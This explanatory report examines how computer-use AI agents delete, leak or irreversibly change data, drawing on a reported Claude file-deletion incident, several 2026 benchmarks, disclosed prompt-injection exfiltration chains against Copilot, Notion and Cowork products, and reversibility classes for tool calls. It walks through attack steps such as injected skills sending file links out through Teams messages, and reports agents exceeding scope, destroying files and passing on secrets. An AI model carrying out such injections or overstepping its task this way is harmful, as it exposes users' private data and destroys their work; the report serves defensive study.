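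The reports differ on why the safeguard failed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the safeguard protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says the Python script guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but a junction is not a symbolic link. The Czech explanation is plausible because Python has separate functions for detecting the two. In both accounts, the script treated live folders as part of the mirror.

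This error was therefore a false belief about the current state. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not help, because the script was deleting originals under paths that appeared to belong to the copy. Listing and counting the targets before deleting them might have prevented the loss. The agent expected to delete 7,332 files, and a count of 55,550 would have been a good reason to stop.

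As with Antigravity, the evidence is one user's account. The articles all depend on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Its figures are consistent, since 55,550 minus 7,332 is 48,218, but no independent party appears to have examined the computer. Claude did report the damage promptly, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The client folder could have the same problem. If it contained a junction to the firm's shared templates, a carelessly written script could upload the templates along with the folder and then delete the originals. The inventory step described earlier should therefore record where each path actually leads.

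### Simple operations usually succeed

Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail, which public complaints can't because they don't record the total number of tasks attempted. Zhong and colleagues gave four coding agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Codex completed all of them, Claude Code 98%, GitHub's Copilot 96% and Google's Gemini CLI 75%. Most of Gemini's failures came from a built-in rule against reaching files outside the project folder, so they reflect its permissions more than its skill.

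Agents failed more often when a task went through a symbolic link than when it stayed inside the project folder. Copilot's completion rate fell from 100% to 86%, Gemini's from 92% to 63%, and Claude Code's from 100% to 95%. There were so few tasks that Claude Code's drop amounts to about one failure.

Given these results, trouble with basic commands is unlikely to be why agents lose files. But each task named one operation and one path, so the agent had almost nothing to decide. With the client folder, the agent has to decide what counts as a duplicate and who should see the passwords.

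### Ordinary requests with a harmful outcome

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. Agents work from screenshots on a virtual Ubuntu computer, using programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and an imitation of Gmail.

In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent's own steps cause the harm. The researchers' example is an agent that forwards a document containing confidential credentials to someone outside the organisation. Moving the client folder to where the contractor can open it is similar.

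A run counts as unsafe only if the agent causes a concrete harm. Visiting a phishing site, for instance, counts as safe unless the agent submits personal information. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted a task as a failure if harm occurred in any of the runs. GPT-4o judged most of the runs using written descriptions of what counts as harm in each task. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts for two systems and found close agreement.

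| Agent | Harm when the danger was in the environment | Harm from the agent's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Six open-source agents (range) | 96.2–100% | 90.1–98.6% |
| CoAct-1, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 92.2% |

Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the 300 tasks and Opus in 48.0%. These rates are raised by counting a task as harmful if any one of its three runs was harmful. Opus was unsafe in all three runs on 89 tasks, or about 30%, which is a better measure of how often it fails consistently. On the 25 tasks about sending data to the wrong place, Sonnet caused harm in 92% and Opus in 44%.

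The benchmark measures more than accidents. Attackers would be behind most of the phishing sites and pop-ups, and some tasks in the right-hand column involve malware or fraud. Some of the harms are also debatable. In one task, Opus recognised a gambling site and then wrote the betting strategy guide the user had asked for. The right-hand column is closer to ordinary mistakes, but the researchers designed the tasks to be dangerous, so the rates don't predict how often everyday work will go wrong.

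In the recorded runs of the code-injection tasks, both Claude models read a project's instructions and ran its set-up script without opening the script first. In the harassment tasks, Opus read an abusive message and forwarded it anyway. So looking at a file before acting on it is necessary but may not be enough. An agent could open the password list, see what it contains and still upload it with everything else, because the user asked for the whole folder.

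When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. Once they had started, they rarely stopped, even if the danger became visible only later. In the client-folder task, the agent would probably not see the passwords until it had listed the files and begun comparing them.

CoAct-1 did worse than Sonnet alone even though it used Sonnet to operate the screen. One of its models breaks the task into smaller jobs and hands them to another, and a job such as "type the username" gives little hint of what the whole task will do. To test this explanation, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but had carried out as part of CoAct-1. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of these tasks when given the original request again, and in 79.1% when given the full list of smaller jobs instead.

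An instruction to look for harmful actions and refuse them cut Opus's failure rate to 50% on 50 tasks where it had failed in every run. Sonnet's failure rate on the same tasks fell only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a separate monitoring system, reduced an open-source agent's failure rate from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 tasks from an ordinary computer-use benchmark. Office workers would probably turn off a safeguard that blocked nearly half of their requests.

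### Searching for wordings that fail

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unsafe actions that agents take without an attacker involved. They started from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and looked for small wording changes that would lead an agent to do something unsafe. Each new request still had to be one that a user might plausibly make, and there had to be a safe way to carry it out.

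In one example, the user wants a restricted account on a remotely accessible computer. The agent turns on password login for every account, which gives attackers more ways in. This is a scope error because the user wanted a change for only one account.

AutoElicit works in two stages. First, a language model reads a task and proposes a plausible harm, along with a slightly altered request that makes the harm more likely. Other models score the proposals for realism and discard the weak ones, which left 361 proposals based on 66 tasks. In the second stage, an agent carries out each altered request on a virtual computer. If it causes no harm, a model analyzes what happened and rewords the request, up to ten times.

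The agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Operator, an earlier computer-use agent from OpenAI. When GPT-5 did the rewording, the search found a harmful run for 72.5% of proposals with Haiku, 81.6% with Operator and 85.0% with Opus in tasks involving the operating system. In tasks that used several applications, the rates were 60.8% for Haiku, 67.8% for Operator and 86.7% for Opus. The Opus figures come from a smaller sample of 120 proposals. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers first ran each original task five times and kept only those that caused no harm in any run.

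The automatic evaluator rated only about 10% of Haiku's results and about 15% of Opus's as high or critical. Three researchers checked a sample of the cases it had flagged and confirmed 79.5%. Agreement was lower in a follow-up with Opus 4.5, which used the 30 proposals that had led to the worst results with Haiku. In the operating-system tasks, the evaluator reported harm for 93.3% of these proposals, but people confirmed it for only 56.7%.

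The same follow-up included the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The rates were 80% for operating-system tasks and 70% for tasks across several applications, compared with 93.3% and 90% for Opus 4.5 before the human check. The lower rates may not reflect a real improvement, because the researchers had done only a preliminary screening of the Opus 4.6 results, and the human check on Opus 4.5 had removed a large share of the reported harms.

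An 85% success rate for the search is compatible with a low rate of harm in daily use, because an ordinary user doesn't rephrase a request ten times until the agent breaks something. But the search shows that changing a few words in a request that had worked safely is often enough to produce a harmful result. When millions of people phrase the same kind of task in their own way, some will use a harmful wording by chance.

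Jones and colleagues took 117 wordings that people had confirmed and tested them without further changes on seven agents other than the one that had produced them. Each agent had three attempts. The wordings caused harm at least once in 35.0% to 53.8% of cases, depending on the agent, which suggests that different models share some weaknesses.

The agents ranked differently here than in OS-BLIND. EvoCUA-32B, an open-source agent, did slightly better here than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with harm in 35.0% of cases against 41.0%. On the OS-BLIND tasks where harm comes from the agent's own steps, it did much worse, at 96.5% against 62.4%. A buyer therefore can't rely on either benchmark alone to choose the safer agent.

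AutoElicit's definition also excludes slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save", on the grounds that more capable models will make fewer of them. Antigravity's mistaken path would probably count as a slip. The study is about agents that misread what the user wants, so its results can't show how often an agent with the right intention gets a command wrong.

Among the requests that had led to harm, the researchers found a recurring pattern in which a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete too much. Agents did not reliably keep data or limit the extent of a change unless the user told them to. "Remove duplicates" in the client-folder request is similarly vague. A safer version would define duplicates as files with identical contents, limit the search to the client folder, and ask for a list before the agent deletes anything.

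## How data leaks from one tool to another

A leak often takes two or more tool calls. Suppose an agent opens a password list on the user's laptop to check whether it duplicates another file. Later it writes an index of a client folder in the cloud, which a contractor can also open, and saves the index there. If the index describes what each file contains, it may include a password from the list, which the contractor could then read. The user may have allowed the agent to read the list and write the index without agreeing to share passwords with the contractor.

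### From source to sink

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Work on leaks uses a similar pair of terms. A source is a tool through which data enters the agent's context, and a sink is one through which data leaves or changes something. A typical leak has three steps:

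1. The agent reads something through a source, such as a file tool or a mail connector, and the harness adds the result to the prompt.
2. The model works on that text. It may copy a passage, summarise it, or combine it with text from other sources.
3. The agent passes the outcome to a sink, such as a message, an upload or a shared document.

Access rights get lost in the first step. The firm may let only two people open the contract, but the prompt contains the contract's text without that restriction, next to text that anyone may read. Defences that label data by origin, covered later, are meant to keep the restriction attached. The second step makes a leak hard to find by searching for known text, because a summary can reveal a contract's fee without repeating any of its sentences. In the third step, saving a file can leak as much as sending one if unauthorised people can open the folder.

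Some tools are both source and sink, meaning they bring data in and also send it out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and whoever runs the server can record that address. If the agent puts client names in the address, it sends those names to the server. Loading an image from the web can leak data in the same way.

A rule that judges each call separately would let the password index through, because reading the client folder and saving a file in the cloud are both part of the job. A user who reads only the agent's final answer may miss the leak too. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, but almost none of it appeared in their answers to the user. Those models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence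 about current agents.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can upload a password list along with the rest of a client folder without the model ever reading it. If the agent uses a script to copy 1,000 files to the cloud, their contents don't enter its context, so even a model that is careful with passwords has no chance to notice them.

An agent can correctly withhold a file but still leak some of its contents in a summary. Suppose the agent leaves the contract out of the shared folder because it is confidential. If its summary also goes to the contractor and says that it left out "the contract with the 15% discount", the contractor learns about the discount.

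An agent can share a folder too widely even when it sends the link to the right colleague. If the link opens for anyone who has it and the colleague forwards the message, everyone who receives the forwarded message can open the folder too.

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. Kim and colleagues list private data leakage among the risks of such persistent memory. While sorting the client folder, the agent might copy an administrator's login from a password list into its notes. A month later, the user asks for a handover document for the contractor, and the agent includes the login from its notes. Someone reviewing the second task would see the agent read its notes and write a document, but wouldn't see that the login came from a password list.

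The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents for accidental leaks in 12 tasks that involved no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the agent writes welcome emails to two new employees using their predecessors' files. The files contain useful handover notes, but also passwords, health information and an API key, which is a credential for a program. In another task, the agent sends people from two companies a meeting summary based on notes in which one company considers suing the other.

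The institutes tested three unnamed large models. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every task ten times per model. Another model judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key. In the two institutes' pooled results, the three agents did the task itself without error in 52% to 58% of runs. They differed much more in how they handled data, meeting every safety criterion in 45%, 49% and 79% of runs. Only 18% to 40% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

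A single breach makes a run unsafe, even if the agent met all the other criteria. The results also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The safest model had a breach in one of 120 runs of the six tasks designed in Singapore, but in 46 of 106 runs of the Korean tasks, several of which ask the agent to turn internal material into something public. A company that tested this model only on the Singapore tasks would have had little warning of the breaches in the Korean ones.

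### How often current agents overshare

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and Calendar. It measured contextual integrity, meaning that information goes only where the norms of its setting allow. For example, a home address belongs in a delivery order but not in a meeting invitation to strangers.

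For each scenario, a language model listed the items the agent must not disclose and the people who must not receive them. Guo and colleagues kept an item only if the model rejected its disclosure from all three points of view (strict, moderate and relaxed about privacy) and a privacy law or policy also ruled it out. The instructions never call for protected items, but they encourage the agent to include too much, for instance by requesting a briefing that makes sense without other documents. In one run, an agent using GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a sensitive record from the background check.

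| Harness and model | Tasks completed | Leak in the first run | Leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
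| OpenClaw, Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates almost certainly overstate everyday leakage, because Guo and colleagues kept only the candidate tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. The differences between agents are more useful to a buyer. Every agent completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, so a high completion rate gives no assurance about privacy. Leakage depends on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and on 43.6% in OpenClaw.

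Leak rates varied widely by type of data. Averaged over the 12 agents, personal preferences leaked in 84.7% of cases and booking details in 76.5%, compared with 29.4% for US social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card information. The agents based on Claude and GPT-6 were also generally better at protecting passwords. The contract in the client folder could therefore be at greater risk than the password list, because a discount or a delivery date doesn't look secret by itself.

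*PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often ten agents fetched data that their task did not require. The rate ranged from 7% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more unneeded data, perhaps partly because the weakest agents gave up before they reached anything sensitive. In Guo and colleagues' test, where all the agents finished nearly everything, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest leak rates. Fetching unneeded data does not itself leak it, but once the data is in the context, any later call can pass it on.

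### When an outsider gives the instructions

An outsider who can contact an agent may get data out of it with an ordinary request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that held a man's mental health diagnosis. His former wife set up a shared page and invited the agent to fill in a section, where it wrote about his health. The agent had instructions to check identity and consent whenever someone requested information, but it treated the page as joint work and did not start the check.

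Shim and colleagues tried three indirect approaches of this kind against those instructions. The agent leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% under the earlier attacks that the instructions were written to stop. In one approach, the agent is asked to clean up a list of true and false records, and it reveals which are true by refusing to delete them. Searching the agent's output for sensitive words would not catch this, because the agent never writes the facts themselves.

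With prompt injection, the outsider doesn't have to talk to the agent. The researcher Abi Raghuram demonstrated this in September 2025 on the agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and databases. As Willison describes it, a user asks the agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. Following them, the agent reads the team's client list and puts names and revenue figures into a web search request, which delivers them to the attacker's server. The source is a file the user chose to open, and the sink is a search tool, which few people would think of as a way to send data.

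The outsider's PDF in the client folder could work in the same way. If the agent mistakes a sentence in the PDF for part of its task, it uses the office worker's access on the outsider's behalf.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norman Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the file that held the system's billing records, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights.

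In both cases, someone without permission names a target, and a program with permission acts on it. The compiler expected a file name there, but an agent can take a whole course of action from text that the user meant only as material to sort. The accidental upload of the password list is different because nobody without access directed the agent to it. If the agent acted on each instruction with the rights of whoever wrote it, the PDF attack would fail, but the upload would still happen because that instruction came from the user.

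### Three conditions in one session

Willison's rule of thumb, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), is that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attack needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker steals, and the external channel sends that data to the attacker.

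The rule is needed because a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks he had collected, usually by closing the channel through which data left. Vendors can't do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers through MCP, because no single vendor controls the combination. A mail connector alone meets all three conditions, since anyone can write to the mailbox, it contains private messages, and the agent can send from it.

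Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into advice for developers. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also covers actions that send no data out of the company, such as deleting the client folder on an injected instruction. If a task needs all three properties, Meta advises that the agent should not work alone and that a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

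Moving the client folder requires access to private data and a change of state, so untrustworthy input is the only property the agent can give up. It can avoid most of that input if a script computes the PDF's fingerprint and uploads the file, and the model receives only the fingerprint and the file name. The outsider may have chosen the name, but it leaves far less room for instructions than a document does. The agent could then treat the PDF as a duplicate only if its fingerprint matched another file's, and would have to leave any closer reading to the user.

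Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent might first research something on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This only helps if the change also cuts off anything an attacker has already planted. Starting a fresh session has the same limitation if the agent carries over notes from the old one. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents from July 2026, including poisoned memory, in which an attacker gets false or malicious text into such notes.

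The main objection to the rule is that agents are useful largely because they combine the three properties. An assistant that answers mail has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, says that agents already in use at companies often have all three. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive, and that users may approve warnings without thinking. The rule therefore works better as a guide to where to add checks than as a ban.

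Models that better resist prompt injection could reduce the need for other safeguards. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he would like to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. The test covered a programming agent, so it is only limited evidence about agents connected to mail and cloud drives.

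Accidents such as the upload of the password list would still happen, and Meta says that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### Leaks that researchers have disclosed

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, has had this problem several times. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, in which an attacker's email made Copilot send out data without the user clicking anything. The Next Web reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for EchoLeak and groups it with two later Copilot leaks, Reprompt and SearchLeak, which each needed one click.

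The same researchers, by then part of Cato Networks, later found three more paths, which they named ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each started with an email from the attacker. When Copilot later processed the email as part of a normal request, it could collect any mail or document the employee had access to. The data then left through an image address, through links in documents Copilot had generated, or through the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft's filter against injected instructions did not stop them. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

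The usual remedy is to close the outward channel that researchers reported. This stops that leak but leaves the weakness that lets an email instruct the assistant. A large office suite has many features that contact other servers, so data can leak again if someone finds another usable channel.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, leaked through a message to the user's own inbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by a security company, traces the path from OneDrive and SharePoint:

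1. The user adds a skill, which is a file of instructions for the agent, without knowing that it contains an injection.
2. The agent obtains download links for the user's files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without signing in.
3. It places the links in a Teams message to the user, in a form that contacts an outside server when the message is displayed.
4. The user opens the message, and the attacker receives the links.

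According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks before it sends a message, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. That exception seems sensible if a message to oneself is considered private. The injection worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and also with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced model available. Five trials of one injection can't establish a general success rate, but they show that the attack path worked reliably.

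PromptArmor describes this as a risk of the product's design and reports no fix. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but then people can't print or sync the affected files or open them in Word. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, the company told Microsoft about a separate flaw in the same product's sandbox on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated the problem. In a guide for security staff, PromptArmor points out that email and Teams messages can each bring an attacker's text into Cowork and carry Cowork's output to other people.

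Local files have leaked through a desktop agent too. Claude Cowork restricts which internet addresses its agent can contact, but the permitted addresses included Anthropic's own. In January 2026, Willison reported PromptArmor's finding that a prompt-injected agent could upload the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. A list of trusted destinations couldn't prevent this because the attacker's account was on a trusted service.

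A flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure could expose email that ChatGPT read through its Gmail connector. ChatGPT runs code for different customers in separate containers, which could not contact each other directly. However, they all installed software through the same internal service, and each could read notes that another had left there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research used this service to move a test victim's email into another account. The victim first had to receive a prompt or a shared conversation that led the agent to check the service. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

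None of these reports names a real victim. Attackers have stolen Gmail and Drive data, but by simpler means. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), a commentary from a security vendor, examines breaches at the software companies Vercel and Composio, in which the attackers used stolen access tokens. Connectors hold the same kind of credential, and anyone who has one can read the files without misleading an agent.

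The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. An agent hijacked by prompt injection works through the user's account and opens files the user is allowed to open, so its activity can look like normal work in a company's records. In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork, the list of completed steps showed that the agent had sent a Teams message, but not what the message contained.

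## Which operations can be undone

When people discover a harmful tool call late, whether they can undo it depends on the operation. Moving a file to the cloud trash and deleting it from the command line both remove it from its folder, but usually only the trashed file can be restored.

### Restoring the earlier state

Restoration, or rollback, means returning to exactly the state before the change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

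1. A version history, or a copy made beforehand, records the earlier state in full.
2. The party that made the change can write the earlier state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent renames all 1,000 files in the client folder. A log of the old names meets the first condition, but the agent can't restore those names if it can no longer write to the folder. And if a colleague has already sent the client a letter quoting the new names, restoring the old ones won't correct the letter.

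A record of the state before an operation can easily be incomplete. Git's "soft reset" command takes back a commit, which is a saved set of changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a soft reset after an ordinary commit restored everything they measured. After a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files but not Git's record of the pending merge.

Whether an operation can be undone can also depend on the program. The same researchers typed drafts into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. They used two short drafts on a local test page, so the results don't cover webmail that saves drafts on a server. Still, an agent that operates the screen can't tell from the words "close tab" whether the user can recover an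 unfinished message.

### Compensating for a change

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a later action, called compensation, may still offset the effect. If an agent sends a colleague the wrong link, a second message with the right one solves the problem, although both messages remain in the inbox. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee.

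Sagas, a database technique from 1987, split a long job into smaller steps and give each step an action to offset it. The technique suits a job that spans a laptop and a cloud drive, because neither store has to wait for the other to finish before making its changes permanent. However, someone must decide whether the result of the offsetting actions is good enough. Restoring a file has a stricter test, since a program can compare the restored file with the saved one.

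### Disclosure has no undo

If a contractor has already opened a firm's password list, withdrawing his access doesn't undo the disclosure. A backup doesn't help either, because the firm hasn't lost any data.

Changing the passwords is compensation and doesn't reverse anything the contractor did with them before the change. No similar remedy exists for the discount in the confidential contract.

Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if moving a shared file notifies other people as a side effect, they classify the move by whether the agent can reverse it. They acknowledge that the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance.

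### When a rollback destroys later work

Suppose the agent saves a copy of a contract at 10:00 and then edits the original. At 11:00 a colleague adds a clause. At noon the user notices the agent's edit was wrong and restores the 10:00 copy, which removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's clause.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a text file after such a sequence, with four versions of the file:

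- Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit every time.
- Restoring only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit never lost later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if they were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for a person.

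A similar test with a database shows why checking that everything looks as it did before isn't enough. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was gone.

These tests ran one change at a time, so they don't show what happens when a colleague is typing during the rollback. Other people's work is also at risk when a cloud service returns a whole shared folder to an earlier time, which could remove a week of their edits along with the agent's.

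### Five classes of operation

Waghmare and Sufi sort operations into five classes, R0 to R4. Zhai and colleagues use four, and the last column below gives the nearest match.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user | Reversible |
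| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and credentials | Ask each time | Compensable or Irreversible, depending on the cost |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Never act without explicit approval | Irreversible |

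Zhai and colleagues use the name "Idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The name is misleading because an upload that is safe to repeat is also idempotent in the usual sense, but it would not belong to this class.

Zhai and colleagues designed the simpler scheme to estimate how hard it would be to change course halfway through a task, and it is enough for that. Adding R3 helps with permissions because it covers cases where recovery is possible but the agent can't do it alone. For example, Davidov says his family's photos came back only after Apple's support staff pointed him to a recovery feature.

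Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A call their software doesn't recognise counts as R4. If the harness saves a copy before editing a private file, a company can lower the edit from its original class to R1, but the software restores the original class if the copy fails. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi assume that a call does what it was asked, so their classes don't cover an upload that silently misses some files.

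### The client folder, operation by operation

The table below applies these definitions to the running example. The class of most operations depends on what copies exist and who has access.

| Operation | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fingerprints of files on the laptop | R0 | R1 if the files are placeholders, because opening them downloads their contents |
| Edit a local file after saving a copy | R1 | R4 if there is no copy or earlier version |
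| Upload a file to a private cloud folder | R1 | R3 if the contractor can open the folder, and R4 once he has opened the file |
| Delete a local file from the command line | R4 | R1 if the agent has checked another copy and can restore it |
| Move a cloud file to the trash | R1 | R3 if only another person can restore it, and R4 if the recovery period ends with no other copy |
| Empty the cloud trash | R4 | R1 if the agent can restore the files from another full copy |
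| Open a private folder to anyone with the link | R3 | R4 once an outsider has opened a file |
| Send a message about the folder | R4 | R2 if only the colleague receives it and a correction would fix any mistake |

Changing the link setting back takes one call, but the operation is still R3 because that class includes all changes to access. This precaution is sensible because an agent that reverses the setting after ten minutes may have no way to tell whether anyone used the link.

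Deleting the originals is R4 before the upload but R1 after the agent has compared their checksums with those of the cloud copies. The command is the same in both cases, so a harness can't classify the deletion correctly from the command alone.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers with AI assistance. They put 333 tools that change nothing in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 contains 57% of the 203 tools that change something. These figures count available tools and don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

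The labels are drafts, and the only review of them gives little confidence in their accuracy. It covered 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2. The reviewer, Sufi, was a coauthor of the study, and for most of the tools he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label on 75. He put 67 of the others in a higher class and six in a lower one.

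The draft labels and Sufi's ratings disagreed most about R1, the class that would let an agent change things without asking. Of the 31 tools the draft put in R1, Sufi left only one there. Either he is right and almost every tool that the draft treats as safely restorable should require approval, or he is wrong and even someone who helped write the definitions can't apply them consistently. Waghmare and Sufi attribute some of the differences to assumptions about who might see a change and who can carry out the recovery.

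The software also passed all 738 checks of its classification rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

### The risk hints in MCP

Harnesses that connect to tools through MCP may already have some information about risk. The people who maintain the standard describe four optional hints in a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026):

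- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` separates tools that may destroy or overwrite something from those that only add to it.
- `idempotentHint` marks a tool that is safe to call again with the same input.
- `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside parties or content.

If a server provides no hints, the harness should assume that the tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to the post, many servers leave the hints out, and harnesses vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

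A server can also give false hints. Nothing in the standard stops a tool marked as read-only from deleting files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore requires harnesses to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A firm can reasonably let hints from its own server determine whether the user sees a prompt, but it shouldn't do so with hints from an unknown supplier's server.

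None of the four hints indicates whether the user can recover a file. A tool that moves files to the trash and one that erases them permanently could both carry `destructiveHint`. Another Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 describes a possible `reversibleHint` that would distinguish the two.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much this matters by translating the hints into their classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches the outside world became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. The translated class differed from their own label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, or about a quarter.

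For 61 tools, the hints and labels lead to different decisions about whether to ask the user. Using the hints would require approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the labels, and skip approval for 20 that do. Ten of those 20 were marked read-only but labeled R4. The labels proved unreliable in Sufi's review, so it isn't possible to tell whether the hint or the label was wrong in each case. Some mismatches are also unavoidable because the translation can never produce R2.

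### Replaying old attacks

To see how such classes might work as a permission rule, Waghmare and Sufi studied 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They counted the calls in each recording for which a given rule would have required approval, without running the agent again.

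Under the main rule, a call's classification depends on the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. This rule was compared with one that requires confirmation before changes but not before reads, and with one that requires it only for high-severity calls.

| Rule | Attack actions that would need approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
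|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

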